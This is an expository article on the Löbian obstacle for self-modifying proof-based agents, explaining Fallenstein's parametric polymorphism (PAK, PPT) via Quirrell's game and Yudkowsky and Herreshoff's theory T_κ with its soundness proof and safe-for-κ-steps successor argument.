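# Parametric polymorphism and model polymorphism in self-trusting agents

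## Why an agent that acts only on proofs cannot simply trust its successor

Parametric polymorphism is a technique that lets a self-modifying agent approve a successor that reasons with the same mathematical theory. Benya (Benja) Fallenstein, later a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, proposed it in 2012. The agent cannot simply assume that whatever its own theory proves is true, because Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic, shows that a theory containing this assumption about itself is inconsistent and proves everything. Fallenstein's technique adds to the theory a symbol for an unknown number of remaining steps, and the agent proves each successor safe for that many steps. Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar later built a related technique, model polymorphism, in HOL4, a program for writing and checking formal proofs.

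### An agent that waits for a proof

An agent that acts only on proofs has some default behaviour, such as doing nothing, and departs from it only when it has a proof that another action is acceptable. "Acceptable" might mean that the action causes no disaster, or that its expected result is at least as good as the default's. A proof, in the logician's sense, is a finite list of formulas, each an axiom or a consequence of earlier formulas by a fixed rule, which a simple program can check.

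Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine (2003) has this design. It rewrites its own code once its internal search finds a proof that the rewrite is worthwhile. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) lists it as a direct precedent for work on self-improvement. Small working systems now exist too. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes an interpreter (a program that runs other programs) that changes its own rules only when the change comes with a proof that the Lean proof checker accepts. The interpreter accepted a rule under which a number applied to other numbers multiplies them, so that (2 3 4) gives 24 while (+ 1 2) still gives 3. It rejected a change that would have doubled every numerical result, because nobody can prove that such a change preserves the behavior of existing programs.

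Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, which announced his paper with Marcello Herreshoff on this problem, argues for insisting on proof, even though testing is much easier, because the risk left by testing accumulates over repeated rewrites. Suppose testing leaves a 1 per cent chance, independent each time, that a rewrite corrupts the agent's goals. After a hundred rewrites, the chance of at least one corruption is about 63 per cent. With proofs, the risk does not accumulate in this way, because if the axioms are true, the hundredth theorem is as safe as the first.

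Yudkowsky limits the claim to certain kinds of self-modification inside the predictable environment of a computer chip, and concedes that the paper is "very far off from how a realistic AI would work". He defends the work by comparing it to chess, where a description of a perfect player with unlimited computing power is not enough to build IBM's Deep Blue, but a person who cannot even produce that description has misunderstood the game. One commenter objected that so many models of a future AI are possible that work on any single one will almost certainly turn out irrelevant. Yudkowsky answered that a formalism with known defects at least lets people state exactly what it cannot do. This is a fair defence of studying the problem, but it leaves open how much the answer will matter to real machines.

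Building a successor is one of the actions open to such an agent. It might start a new program, assemble a second computer or overwrite its own code. To approve any of these, the agent has to prove something about everything the successor will go on to do, and the natural argument is short:

1. The successor acts only when its theory proves the action acceptable. (The agent can check this by reading the successor's source code.)
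2. Whatever the successor's theory proves is true.
3. Therefore every action that the successor takes is acceptable.

The agent's designers would have used the same argument to satisfy themselves that the agent was safe to switch on. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares want the agent to be able to apply it to its successor, but there is a problem in line 2 of the argument.

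### What Löb's theorem forbids

Peano arithmetic, or PA, is the standard set of axioms for the natural numbers with addition, multiplication and proof by induction. Formulas and proofs are finite strings of symbols, so a number can encode each one. This makes "a proof of φ exists" a statement about numbers, which PA can express. Logicians abbreviate this statement as □φ, which is a different claim from φ being true.

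A theory is sound if everything it proves is true. PA has no single formula for "true", so the usual substitute for a statement of soundness is an infinite list of axioms, one for each formula φ:

□φ → φ

This is the reflection schema: if the theory proves φ, then φ. An agent reasoning about a successor needs a slightly stronger form, because it does not know which action the successor will choose. It gives each possible action a number k, writes φ(k) for "action k is acceptable", and requires

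for every number k: □φ(k) → φ(k).

This is the uniform reflection schema. The box in both formulas may refer to the theory that contains them or to a different one, and everything below depends on which. Here, one theory "trusts" another when its axioms include the uniform reflection schema for the other.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem limits what a theory can prove about itself: no consistent theory that contains enough arithmetic proves its own consistency. Löb's theorem is sharper. It came out of a puzzle that Leon Henkin had set about a formula which expresses its own provability: is that formula provable, or can the theory not settle it? Löb, in *Solution of a problem of Leon Henkin* (1955), answered that it is provable. The general theorem, for any theory T with enough arithmetic, runs:

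If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

By Löb's theorem, T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ" only for those formulas φ that it can prove anyway. This is useless to a parent agent, which wants to rely on proofs that its successor will find later, about situations the parent has never examined.

Suppose that T contains its own reflection schema. Taking φ to be 0 = 1, the schema gives □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1, so by Löb's theorem T proves 0 = 1. Gödel's theorem also shows that T is inconsistent. Since T refutes 0 = 1, the axiom □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 amounts to "T does not prove 0 = 1", which states that T is consistent, and a theory that proves its own consistency is inconsistent. Arbital's *Löb's theorem* (an entry in an online reference work) points out that Gödel's theorem follows immediately from Löb's by this choice of φ.

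One can write such a theory down. Fallenstein and Soares note that the diagonal lemma, a standard device, allows a set of axioms to refer to the theory they define. But an agent that adopted the resulting theory could find a proof that any given action is acceptable.

*Working through a small tiling result* (Payor, 2025) gives an example that has more to do with choosing successors than 0 = 1 does. Someone offers a program chocolate, which it should accept, and then shows it the source code of other programs, which it may accept as successors. A program is good if every program in every finite chain of accepted successors that starts from it takes the chocolate. The original program accepts a successor exactly when its theory T proves that the successor is good.

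Suppose T proves that this program is good. Then T also proves that any successor the program accepts is good. In other words, for every program Y, T proves "if T proves that Y is good, then Y is good". Let Y be a program that refuses chocolate. By Löb's theorem, T proves that Y is good. But T also proves that Y is not good, since this follows from Y's code, so T is inconsistent. A consistent T therefore cannot prove that a copy of the program is good, although anyone who believes T to be sound can see that the copy is harmless.

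Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this difficulty the Löbian obstacle. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) still says it prevents an agent from fully certifying a successor, and settles for approximate trust over a limited period.

### Seven rewrites and no more

Löb's theorem prevents a consistent theory from trusting itself, but not from trusting a weaker theory. This suggests a simple repair, which Fallenstein and Soares take from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff. Let T_0 be ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. Let T_1 be T_0 together with the uniform reflection schema for T_0, which states, for each formula φ, that for every number k, if T_0 proves φ(k), then φ(k). Let T_2 add the same schema for T_1, and so on, so that each T_(n+1) trusts T_n. Set theorists commonly assume that ZFC remains consistent when one adds a strongly inaccessible cardinal, a set so large that the sets below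 it satisfy all the axioms of ZFC. If that assumption holds, all these theories are consistent.

An agent that starts with T_7 can approve a successor that uses T_6, because line 2 of the argument is now among its axioms. That successor can approve one that uses T_5, and each further rewrite lowers the index by one until the seventh produces an agent that uses T_0. This agent can still prove ordinary actions acceptable, but the same argument cannot justify an eighth rewrite, because ZFC contains no reflection schema for any theory in the tower.

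Fallenstein and Soares call this "solution", in quotation marks, not particularly satisfactory. Every rewrite uses up a level, whether it corrects one line of code or redesigns the agent completely. Starting higher only postpones the end, since T_1000 allows a thousand rewrites. Logicians can continue the tower past every T_n with levels numbered by infinite ordinals, but this doesn't solve the problem. An agent at the first infinite level has to pick a specific lower level for its successor, and every lower level is finite, so the countdown begins from there. Starting at a higher infinite level also fails, because every descending sequence of ordinals ends after finitely many steps.

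### Three demands that collide

The agent's designers make three demands of it, each for a good reason. The agent could avoid the difficulty if they asked less of it.

The parent must be able to trust its successor without predicting its exact actions. In a discussion under Fallenstein's first post on the subject, Yudkowsky observed that a parent that works out every action of its successor in advance can never build one smarter than itself. He is interested in successors with more memory and faster processors. Checking cases one by one is also hopeless, because a successor with only twenty on-off sensors can receive more than a million combinations of readings, and the parent would have to check its actions and the states of the world as well. The parent therefore has to reason about the successor's design. Arbital's *Vingean reflection* gives the example of Deep Blue, whose programmers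 could not foresee its moves but had good reason to believe it was playing to win because they knew how it searched. In formal terms, the parent may refer to the successor's actions only through phrases such as "for every action", which is why it needs the uniform schema.

The successor must also be able to resemble its parent. Fallenstein and Soares expect a self-improving system to modify itself regularly while leaving most of its architecture alone, and the theory it reasons in is part of that architecture. The tower does not meet this requirement, because a parent and its successor can never share a theory.

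Finally, the agent must judge building another agent as it would any other action. Programmers can use quining to give a program a description of its own source code, and have it accept exact copies of itself without further argument. Yudkowsky objected that such a program applies one standard to changes in itself and another to changes in the world. A copy it built out of loose transistors would not get the special treatment. Fallenstein and Soares's model applies the same standard to both, because an action determines both what the agent does in the outside world and what state it will be in afterwards. Leaving one's code unchanged is therefore also a choice of successor. An agent with T_7 that wants to stay exactly as it is tomorrow faces the same obstacle as one that plans to rewrite itself.

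If all three demands hold, the parent needs the uniform reflection schema for its own theory, which Löb's theorem rules out. A commenter under Fallenstein's post suggested that an agent which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, instead of relying on proofs, might not face a Löbian problem. An early result was discouraging. Fallenstein and Soares report that a probabilistic system by Paul Christiano and colleagues, designed to avoid the obstacle, lets an agent put off a task forever in almost the same way as over-trusting proof-based agents do. One failed system does not rule out the probabilistic approach, but it suggests that the problem is not specific to formal proofs.

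### An unknown number in place of the level

The tower fails because each agent in it has a definite level, so the levels eventually run out. In *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1* (2012), Fallenstein proposed leaving the level open by adding to the theory a symbol that stands for some natural number, with no axiom that fixes which one. Parent and successor can then use the same theory. When the successor has proved something about that number of steps, the parent can rely on it for one step fewer. The theory T_κ of 2013 is a later form of the same idea.

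Fallenstein arrived at this approach from a more general observation. Because of arguments like Löb's, mathematicians usually have to replace a single object with a hierarchy, such as a series of truth predicates or a tower of theories. In many fields, they then recover part of what they lost by using objects that "live on multiple levels of the hierarchy at the same time". Fallenstein tentatively called this "the parametric polymorphism trick".

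The term "parametric polymorphism" comes from programming languages. In his 1967 lectures *Fundamental Concepts in Programming Languages*, the British computer scientist Christopher Strachey distinguished two ways in which one operation can work on several types of data. The sign + is polymorphic in an ad hoc way, since whole numbers and decimal fractions each need their own rule for addition. His example of parametric polymorphism is a function called Map, which applies a given function f to every member of a list. If f turns things of type α into things of type β, then Map turns a list of α's into a list of β's. The same definition of Map works for any types α and β.

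Fallenstein's own illustration, the identity function, is closer to the problem of self-trust. This function returns whatever it is given. In Alonzo Church's simple theory of types, every function has a fixed type and none can take itself as its argument. In a polymorphic system, the identity function has the type α → α for any α, so a programmer can write id(id) and use the function at two types at once. The outer copy takes functions as its input and the inner copy is such a function, so no function is applied to itself at a single type. A theory with an open level works the same way, with numbers in place of types. Read at level 7, the theory trusts the same axioms read at level 6, and the agent never has to write either number down.

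## The first version, a theory with an unknown number K tested in a game

Fallenstein tested the idea in a game before applying it to anything like a real agent. The "open problem" in the title of *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1* is how an AI can replace itself with a better one that believes as much mathematics as the original, a question Yudkowsky raised in a talk. The game keeps the part of this problem about trust and leaves out most of the rest.

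### Professor Quirrell's game

The player starts with a score of one. Professor Quirrell, named after a teacher in the Harry Potter books, picks a computer program and shows the player its source code. The player then has three options. Taking the winnings ends the game and lets the player keep the score. Self-destructing ends the game, and the player loses everything. Doubling down doubles the score and gives the program control of the next move. In the next round, Quirrell shows another program, and the first program chooses from the same three options. If it doubles down, the new program moves next.

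Doubling down is therefore a handover, and Quirrell will use it to cause a self-destruct if he can. A program that never self-destructs may still accept a program that does, or a program that accepts one that does, and so on. The player has to rule out every such case. A player who never doubles down is safe but scores only one point, while ten safe handovers are worth 1,024.

Fallenstein left out a large part of Yudkowsky's problem, comparing how much good the old and new programs would do. In the game, a program is either safe or unsafe. The game also leaves out gambling. When a commenter asked whether enough points could ever justify a coin flip between winning them and self-destructing, Fallenstein replied that the kind of solution the game is meant to test has to assume that no number of points could. Another commenter proposed accepting only programs written in a special language with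 no self-destruct instruction. Fallenstein answered that such a player would probably reject the first program Quirrell offered. Quirrell stands for the part of an AI that proposes rewrites by guesswork, and the player stands for the part that checks them, so the player has to judge whatever program Quirrell offers.

### AI(7) accepts AI(6) but not itself

The natural first attempt uses the tower of theories from the previous section, this time built on Peano arithmetic. PA(0) is PA itself. PA(n+1) is PA(n) together with an axiom for each formula C: if PA(n) proves C, then C. The agent AI(n) works as follows when Quirrell shows it a program p:

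1. It goes through the first 3^^^3 theorems of PA(n).
2. If one of them is "p is safe", it doubles down.
3. Otherwise it takes the winnings.

The number 3^^^3 is a tower of about 7.6 trillion threes, each the exponent of the one below it. No physical computer could count that far. Fallenstein only needs a search that is finite and long enough to find any proof a person could write down.

As with T_7 and T_6, AI(7) doubles down on AI(6) because PA(7) trusts the proofs on which AI(6) acts. However, AI(7) cannot use the same reasoning to accept a copy of itself.

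Even the kindest Quirrell can only delay the end of the run. He starts the player with AI(7), then shows AI(6), AI(5) and so on, until the run ends with AI(0) taking over at a score of 256. Fallenstein wanted an agent that uses the same general reasoning as AI(n), without a special rule for recognising its own code, and still accepts an indefinitely long sequence of variants of itself.

### A theory with a blank in it

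Fallenstein's answer is to add a symbol K, for the unknown number, to the language of arithmetic. The theory PAK is Peano arithmetic in this larger language together with an axiom for each sentence C that does not contain K:

if PA(K) proves C, then C.

The names PA(K) and PAK are easy to confuse. PA(K) is the K-th level of the tower, where K is unknown, and PAK is a new theory that trusts this level from outside. One commenter thought they were the same and concluded that the proposal "instantly dies by Lob's Theorem", as it would if PA(K) trusted itself. Fallenstein agreed that the name was a bad choice.

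A single proof in PAK yields infinitely many proofs, one for each level of the tower, because replacing K with the numeral n throughout turns it into a proof in PA(n+1). For example, replacing K with 0 gives a proof in PA(1), since the axioms then express trust in PA(0).

The statement the agent proves must also contain K. A program is safe for n steps if no chain of at most n moves, starting with that program and with each program accepting the next, ends in a self-destruct. Every program is safe for 0 steps. A program is safe for 1 step if it never self-destructs. To be safe for 2 steps, it must also never accept a program that could self-destruct on its first move. In general, a program is safe for n+1 steps exactly when it never self-destructs and accepts only programs that are safe for n steps.

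The agent AIK differs from AI(n) in that it searches the theorems of PAK and looks for "p is safe for K steps".

One commenter used a family of traps to argue against reading this as an agent that plans ahead for some fixed number of moves. TRAP(0) self-destructs whatever Quirrell shows it. TRAP(1) accepts TRAP(0) and otherwise takes the winnings, TRAP(2) accepts only TRAP(1), and so on. TRAP(151) is safe for 151 steps, so an agent that requires 150 safe steps will accept it. Quirrell then shows TRAP(150), TRAP(149) and the rest, down to TRAP(0), which self-destructs.

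This attack defeats any agent that fills in a number for K, but AIK leaves K unspecified. To accept TRAP(151), AIK needs a PAK proof that TRAP(151) is safe for K steps. Substituting 152 for K would turn that proof into a PA(153) proof of a false statement, that TRAP(151) is safe for 152 steps. If PA(153) is sound, neither proof exists, and AIK takes the winnings.

The same reasoning shows that AIK is permanently safe. Whenever AIK accepts a program p, PA(1) proves that p is safe for 0 steps, PA(2) proves that it is safe for 1 step, and so on. So if every theory in the tower is sound, p will never lead to a self-destruct. AIK itself cannot draw this conclusion, and proves safety only for K steps. A later section discusses how much mathematical strength is lost by using the unknown K, and whether extra axioms such as K > 1, K > 2 and so on could recover some of it.

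### How AIK accepts itself

An agent that accepted only harmless programs would be no better than AI(0) if it could not also accept itself. Fallenstein's argument that AIK does so has four steps, all of which PAK is supposed to be able to carry out:

1. AIK never self-destructs, and it accepts a program p only if PAK proves "p is safe for K steps". Both facts are plain from its code.
2. Suppose AIK accepts p and K is above 0. Putting K−1 for K in the PAK proof gives a PA(K) proof that p is safe for K−1 steps.
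3. PAK trusts PA(K), so p is safe for K−1 steps.
4. AIK therefore never self-destructs and accepts only programs that are safe for K−1 steps. By the general rule, AIK is safe for K steps.

If K is 0, the conclusion holds anyway, since every program is safe for 0 steps.

When K = 0, PAK has nothing to prove. When K = 1, the claim is that AIK will not self-destruct on its own move, which follows from its code. The programs that AIK accepts need only be safe for 0 steps, so the argument does not yet rely on trust.

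K = 2 is the first case that involves trust. AIK must not accept a program p that would self-destruct on the next move. If AIK accepts p, then PAK proves "p is safe for K steps". Substituting 1 for K turns this into a PA(2) proof that p is safe for 1 step. With K = 2, PAK trusts PA(2), so p really is safe for 1 step and will not self-destruct. Together with AIK's own good behaviour, this makes AIK safe for 2 steps. The same argument works for K = 3, using a PA(3) proof that p is safe for 2 steps.

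AIK needs a single proof with K left unspecified, rather than a separate proof for each case. The parent loses one step when it relies on the successor's theorem, and the general rule adds the step back.

The length of the proof matters too, because AIK examines only the first 3^^^3 theorems. A proof that traced AIK's own search step by step would be far too long to be among them. The four steps avoid this because they rely only on the fact that AIK needs a proof before it accepts anything, and not on which proofs it will find. For the same reason, AIK accepts a version of itself that examines 4^^^^4 theorems, a vastly larger number. A parent can thus accept a successor whose search it could never complete, which Yudkowsky requires of an agent that builds something smarter than itself.

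### The error

This proof makes a mistake in how it lowers K. Fallenstein found it while answering a different objection, from the commenter vi21maobk9vp, who said that Fallenstein seemed to infer "p is safe for K steps" from "PAK proves that p is safe for K steps". That inference would be the full self-trust that Löb's theorem forbids. But vi21maobk9vp had overlooked the lowering of K, since the argument concludes only that p is safe for K−1 steps. Fallenstein noticed the mistake while explaining this in a reply, and soon put a notice at the top of the post that the proof had a problem.

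The mistake lies between steps 2 and 3. Suppose K is 8. Step 2 gives a PA(8) proof of the sentence "p is safe for 7 steps", which contains the numeral 7. Step 3 should conclude "p is safe for K−1 steps", which contains the symbol K. When K is 8, the two sentences have the same truth value, but they are different strings of symbols, and Fallenstein's proof uses them as if they were the same.

The axioms of PAK cannot bridge the difference. They include one for the numeral 7 (if PA(K) proves "p is safe for 7 steps", then p is safe for 7 steps), another for the numeral 8, and so on. Using the right one would require a proof in PAK of which numeral equals K−1, and the construction depends on leaving that open. A proof cannot use all of these axioms either, because it is finite. There is no axiom for the sentence with K−1 in it, because Fallenstein had limited the axioms to sentences without K.

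The same problem arises with programs. Step 3 has to hold for every program p that AIK might accept, but each of Fallenstein's axioms covers only one sentence, and so only one program. AI(7) also needs a general statement about programs when it reasons about what AI(6) might accept.

The uniform reflection schema from the previous section would close both gaps. It would let PAK assert, for all numbers p and n at once, that if PA(K) proves "p is safe for n steps", then p is safe for n steps. (Programs are strings, so a number can encode each one.) Taking n to be K−1 then gives step 3 directly. With the uniform schema in PAK and at every level of the tower, the original argument works. The error is that the axioms were too narrow, which affects neither the idea of the unknown K nor the argument that AIK is safe, since that argument only substitutes actual numerals for K.

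### Building the lowering into the axiom

Fallenstein repaired the proof differently, with a new theory. The outline came a day after the first post, in a comment that contained the introduction to Fallenstein's *How to cheat Löb’s Theorem* (2012). The theory is called PPT, for "parametric polymorphism trick". It adds to Peano arithmetic, for each sentence C, which may now contain K, the axiom:

if K > 0 and PPT proves C, then C with K−1 in place of K.

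The definition of PPT no longer includes the tower. PPT refers only to itself, and it accepts its own theorems with K replaced by K−1. If PPT proves "p is safe for K steps" and K is above 0, the axiom directly gives "p is safe for K−1 steps". Because the axiom makes this substitution, no separate step is needed to turn a numeral back into K.

That deals with K, but still not with p. After posting the outline, Fallenstein noticed that the proof needs a statement about every program p, while the axioms again cover one sentence at a time, and added: "Now again unsure whether I can show this. Argh." The full version of *How to cheat Löb's theorem* supplies the missing variable. For each formula F with a blank for a number, it has the axiom:

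for every number x: if K > 0 and PPT proves F(x), then F(x) with K−1 in place of K.

When F is "_ is safe for K steps", this single axiom replaces steps 2 and 3. Steps 1 and 4 are unchanged, and an agent that searches the theorems of PPT accepts itself.

A theory that refers to its own theorems must be checked for consistency. Fallenstein proves the stronger result that every theorem of PPT is true whichever natural number K stands for. The proof is by induction on K. When K is 0, the condition K > 0 fails, so the new axioms add nothing to ordinary arithmetic, and every theorem of PPT is true. Now let K be 1, and suppose PPT proves C. The axiom then amounts to C with K−1, which is 0, in place of K. Since C is a theorem of PPT, it is true when K is 0. The axiom is therefore true when K is 1, and so is every theorem of PPT. The same argument extends the result from 1 to 2, and so on. It still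 works when the variable x is added, because every natural number has a numeral and the axiom can be checked for each numeral separately.

Marcello Herreshoff, Yudkowsky's co-author, objected that PPT seems inconsistent. The sentence 0 = 1 does not contain K, so lowering K leaves it unchanged. PPT therefore seems to have the axiom "if PPT proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", from which PPT could prove 0 = 1 by Löb's theorem. But the actual axiom applies only if K > 0, which PPT cannot prove because all its theorems also hold when K is 0. Löb's theorem requires the implication without that condition, so it does not apply.

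A commenter then asked what happens if someone substitutes 15 for K. The condition becomes 15 > 0, which is provable, but this doesn't bring back the inconsistency, because the substitution produces a new theory whose axioms still refer to what the old PPT proves. The phrase "PPT proves C" contains no K to replace, even when C does, because it refers to C only by a code number. The new theory therefore trusts PPT and not itself, just as PA(1) trusts PA(0), which Löb's theorem allows.

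Another commenter wondered whether one could raise K by one beforehand to cancel out the axiom's lowering of it. One can, but to conclude that p is safe for K steps, PPT must first prove that p is safe for K+1 steps, so each theorem still yields only a weaker one.

The symbol K is essential. Someone suggested using an ordinary number variable instead, so that a proof of a statement about N+1 would establish the same statement about N, but withdrew the idea because 4 > 3 would then imply 3 > 3. Lowering K is harmless because PPT can prove a statement about K only if the statement holds for every value of K, including the next one down.

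### One object on several levels

In this sense, the theory resembles the polymorphic identity function of the previous section. *Parametricity*, a set of lecture slides by White (2016), describes parametricity as hiding "details about the outside world from an implementation". Fallenstein's theory similarly hides the value of K from its own proofs, and a proof that cannot depend on K holds at every level. Just as id(id) uses one definition on two levels at once, PPT trusts its own theorems with K read as 7 when K is 8.

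Fallenstein expected the pattern to turn up elsewhere. In a reasonably powerful programming language where every program halts, no program can run every program in the language, including itself. Fallenstein suggested that one could add a constant K to such a language and write a single interpreter that, when K is n+1, correctly runs programs as they behave when K is n. Another example comes from set theory. Suppose three collections of sets, each contained in the next, all satisfy the axioms of ZFC. ZFC proves that if some set is a model of ZFC, then ZFC is consistent. The same proof lets this theorem apply to the smallest collection inside the middle one, and to both smaller collections inside the largest.

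These examples make the idea plausible, but they do not show that it suits agents. Fallenstein called the general claim fuzzy and acknowledged that a good solution to the rewrite problem might have nothing to do with it. In *Working through a small tiling result* (2025), Payor still hopes that a better theory of self-trust will take a lesson from the idea. Theories also differ from functions. A programmer who writes id(id) can choose the types freely and move the whole expression to as high a level as necessary. In Quirrell's game the levels only go down, by one at each handover, and the argument works because nobody has fixed the starting level.

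The game provides that countdown because every handover happens in a new round. Fallenstein thought the proof was tied too closely to the rounds to be elegant, and wondered whether the trick was "just a hack". He was also not at all sure that the argument would carry over from Quirrell's game to an agent that maximises expected utility.

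## The theory T_κ and agents that are safe for κ steps

A year later, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff used the trick outside Quirrell's game in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). Section 4.2 states Fallenstein's axiom for a general base theory and gives the resulting theory to agents whose world has a clock instead of rounds. ("Tiling" means that an agent can build another of the same kind, which can do the same in turn.) For these agents, building a successor is a physical action that has to pass the same test as any other, and there is no special move for handing over control.

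### An axiom about its own theory

The construction starts from a base theory T, such as Peano arithmetic, whose axioms are true of the ordinary natural numbers. Its language gains one constant, κ, which went informally by the name "the number of ineffable mystery". T_κ consists of T and, for every formula φ with a blank for a number, the axiom:

if κ > 0, then for every number x: if T_κ proves φ(x), then φ(x) holds with κ−1 in place of κ.

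In symbols, this is κ > 0 → ∀x (□φ(x) → φ(x)[κ\κ−1]), where □ means "T_κ proves" and the square brackets mean that κ−1 replaces every κ. Apart from the new name and the free choice of T, this is the axiom of PPT, the theory in Fallenstein's *How to cheat Löb's Theorem*.

A simple inequality illustrates the axiom. T_κ proves 4 < κ + 5, because the inequality holds even when κ is 0, its smallest value. The axiom then implies that if κ > 0, then 4 < (κ − 1) + 5, which simplifies to 4 < κ + 4. This is also true, since κ is at least 1 in this case. T_κ does not prove 5 < κ + 5, which fails when κ is 0.

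T_κ is a single theory with a fixed list of axioms, and those axioms refer to T_κ itself. The κ is only part of the name, so there is no T_3 or T_4. The axioms of Fallenstein's earlier theory, PAK, express trust in a different theory, PA(K), which is the K-th level of a tower of theories. K is a parameter there, so PA(3) and PA(4) are different theories with different theorems.

In a closing remark in *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1*, Fallenstein had already said that a more natural definition of PAK would have used the axiom "if K > 0 and PA(K−1) proves C, then C". Like T_κ, this version has the condition K > 0 and the step down to K−1, but it keeps the tower, which T_κ replaces with the theory itself.

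This makes the agent's reasoning shorter. With PAK, the argument required converting the successor's proof into a proof in PA(K), which is where Fallenstein's first attempt went wrong. When a successor proves a theorem in T_κ, the parent's axiom applies directly to that theorem.

The disadvantage is that someone now has to show that T_κ is true. Each level of the tower depends on the one below, down to plain arithmetic, but T_κ depends partly on itself, and theories that trust themselves have often turned out to be unsound.

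### Why every theorem of T_κ is true

A sentence that contains κ is true or false only once κ has a value. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff prove that every theorem of T_κ is true of the natural numbers, no matter which natural number κ stands for. Like Fallenstein's proof for PPT, their proof is by induction on the value of κ.

The induction depends on the fact that changing the value of κ, say from 7 to 8, can make a true sentence false but can't change what T_κ proves. A proof in T_κ is a finite list of strings, and a program can check it by comparing each line with the axioms and the rules of logic. The program treats κ as a character and doesn't use its value. "T_κ proves φ" is therefore a statement about which lists of strings exist, and, as with PPT, it contains no κ even when φ does.

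Suppose first that κ is 0. The axioms of T are true by assumption. Peano arithmetic's induction axioms for formulas containing κ are also true, since κ is just a particular number. Each new axiom begins with "if κ > 0", so it is true because that condition is false. Since the rules of logic preserve truth, every theorem of T_κ is true when κ is 0.

Now suppose that every theorem is true when κ is n, and let κ be n+1. The axioms of T cause no trouble, so take one of the new axioms, the one for some formula φ. The condition κ > 0 holds this time. The rest of the axiom has to hold for every number x, so pick any number m and suppose that the sentence "T_κ proves φ(m)" is true. Then:

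1. A real, finite proof of φ(m) exists. The value of κ makes no difference to this.
2. By the assumption about n, every theorem of T_κ is true when κ is n. So φ(m) is true when κ is n.
3. When κ is n+1, κ−1 is n. So φ(m) with κ−1 in place of κ is true when κ is n+1.

This makes the axiom true when κ is n+1, so all the axioms, and therefore all the theorems, are true for that value. By induction from 0, they are true when κ is any natural number.

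The argument is not circular, even though the proof in step 1 can use any axiom of T_κ, including the one being examined. Step 2 needs those axioms to be true only when κ is n, and the previous stage of the induction has already established that. The argument also relies on T_κ having the same proofs whatever the value of κ. If it had more proofs at κ = 8 than at κ = 7, we could not infer anything about the additional theorems from the truth of its theorems at 7.

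The argument also relies on the standard model, the ordinary natural numbers. Peano arithmetic has other models, which satisfy all its axioms but contain extra "numbers" larger than every ordinary one. In such a model, the sentence "a proof of φ exists" can be true because one of the extra numbers satisfies the formula for being a proof, although nobody could write that proof down, so Step 1 would fail. The extra numbers also have no numerals, so we could not go through the values of x one at a time.

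For the same reason, it is not enough for T to be consistent. Let T be Peano arithmetic with the additional axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent". By Gödel's second theorem, this T is consistent if Peano arithmetic is, but the additional axiom is false. The theory T_κ built on this T contains Peano arithmetic, so it proves that T_κ proves 0 = 1. The axiom that T_κ adds to T then gives 0 = 1 if κ is above 0, so T_κ proves that κ is 0. No contradiction follows, but an agent with this theory is dangerous. Every program is safe for 0 steps, so the agent can prove that any program is safe for κ steps. The designers therefore have to be right that T is true.

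### What T_κ leaves open about κ

The soundness proof shows that every theorem of T_κ is true for every natural number κ. T_κ therefore cannot prove κ > 0, which is false when κ is 0. It also cannot prove an upper bound on κ. For example, "κ is at most 1,000" is false when κ is 1,001.

The post *tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* describes agents that expect their line of successors to end, because some later agent will discover that κ is not above n. Nate Soares objected in a comment that an agent using parametric polymorphism never discovers anything about κ and can always build another agent like itself. The post's author replied that this is true of Fallenstein's original, but that the post uses a variant in which the agent may ask an outside source whether κ exceeds a given number.

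As in PPT, the condition κ > 0 also keeps Löb's theorem from making the theory inconsistent. If T_κ could prove κ > 0, its axiom for the sentence 0 = 1 would reduce to □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1. T_κ would then prove 0 = 1 by Löb's theorem, as does the theory Fallenstein and Soares describe that has an unconditional reflection schema for itself.

T_κ does prove that it is consistent if κ > 0. Gödel's theorem therefore gives a second reason why T_κ cannot prove κ > 0, since such a proof would yield a proof of its own consistency. An agent that reasons in T_κ cannot rule out κ = 0, and in that case it has no assurance that its own theory or its successor's is consistent. The agents' test has to be one that they can pass without this assurance.

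### A test whose deadline contains κ

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agents live in a world where time advances in ticks. An agent takes an action at time t only if T_κ proves the following about it:

if the agent takes this action, then at every time up to t+κ the world is in its default state or in a goal state.

The default state is the one that results if the agent does nothing, and a goal state is one that the designers want. Since this rules out all other states, it is a form of "safe for κ steps", measured in ticks instead of Quirrell's rounds.

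Because the test accepts the default state as well as the goal, the parent does not have to prove that a successor's search for proofs will succeed, which it usually cannot tell from the source code. A successor that finds no proof and stays idle does no harm. The test therefore also admits a successor that never does anything, so the designers need another way to guarantee that the agent will be useful.

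Timing is the other ingredient. A successor that an agent builds at time t can first act at time t+1.

Suppose an agent at time t is considering building a successor with the same theory and the same test. From the successor's code and the circumstances, the agent can establish that the construction itself does no harm at time t, that the world stays in its default state as long as the successor takes no action, and that the successor takes an action b at a time s only if T_κ proves that b will keep the world in the default state or a goal state at every time up to s+κ.

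The agent then considers two cases. If κ is 0, the deadline t+κ is t. The successor has not yet had a chance to act, and the construction does no harm at time t, so the test is met. The agent does not rely on the successor's theorems in this case.

If κ is above 0, the argument takes four steps:

1. Suppose that the successor takes an action b at time s. It cannot act before t+1, so s is at least t+1.
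2. By the successor's test, T_κ proves that if b happens at s, the world stays in the default state or a goal state up to s+κ.
3. The axiom of T_κ lets the agent accept this theorem with κ−1 in place of κ. So the world stays in the default state or a goal state up to s+κ−1.
4. Since s is at least t+1, s+κ−1 is at least t+κ, which is the agent's own deadline.

The successor has done nothing until time s, and the world is in its default state. If the successor never acts, the default state lasts. In every case the world is in one of the permitted states up to t+κ.

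T_κ can prove each of the two cases, and it can prove that every number is either 0 or greater than 0. It can therefore prove, without assuming anything about κ, that the successor passes the test, so the agent does not need a proof of κ > 0. When κ = 0, the agent cannot trust its successor, but the deadline is so close that it does not need to.

The agent never works out what b and s will be. It reasons about every action and every time at once, so the axiom needs the variable x, which can stand for a code number of the pair. Lowering κ in the successor's theorem changes only the deadline. The successor's source code contains the character κ in its axioms, but its behavior does not depend on what κ stands for, so the description of the world stays the same.

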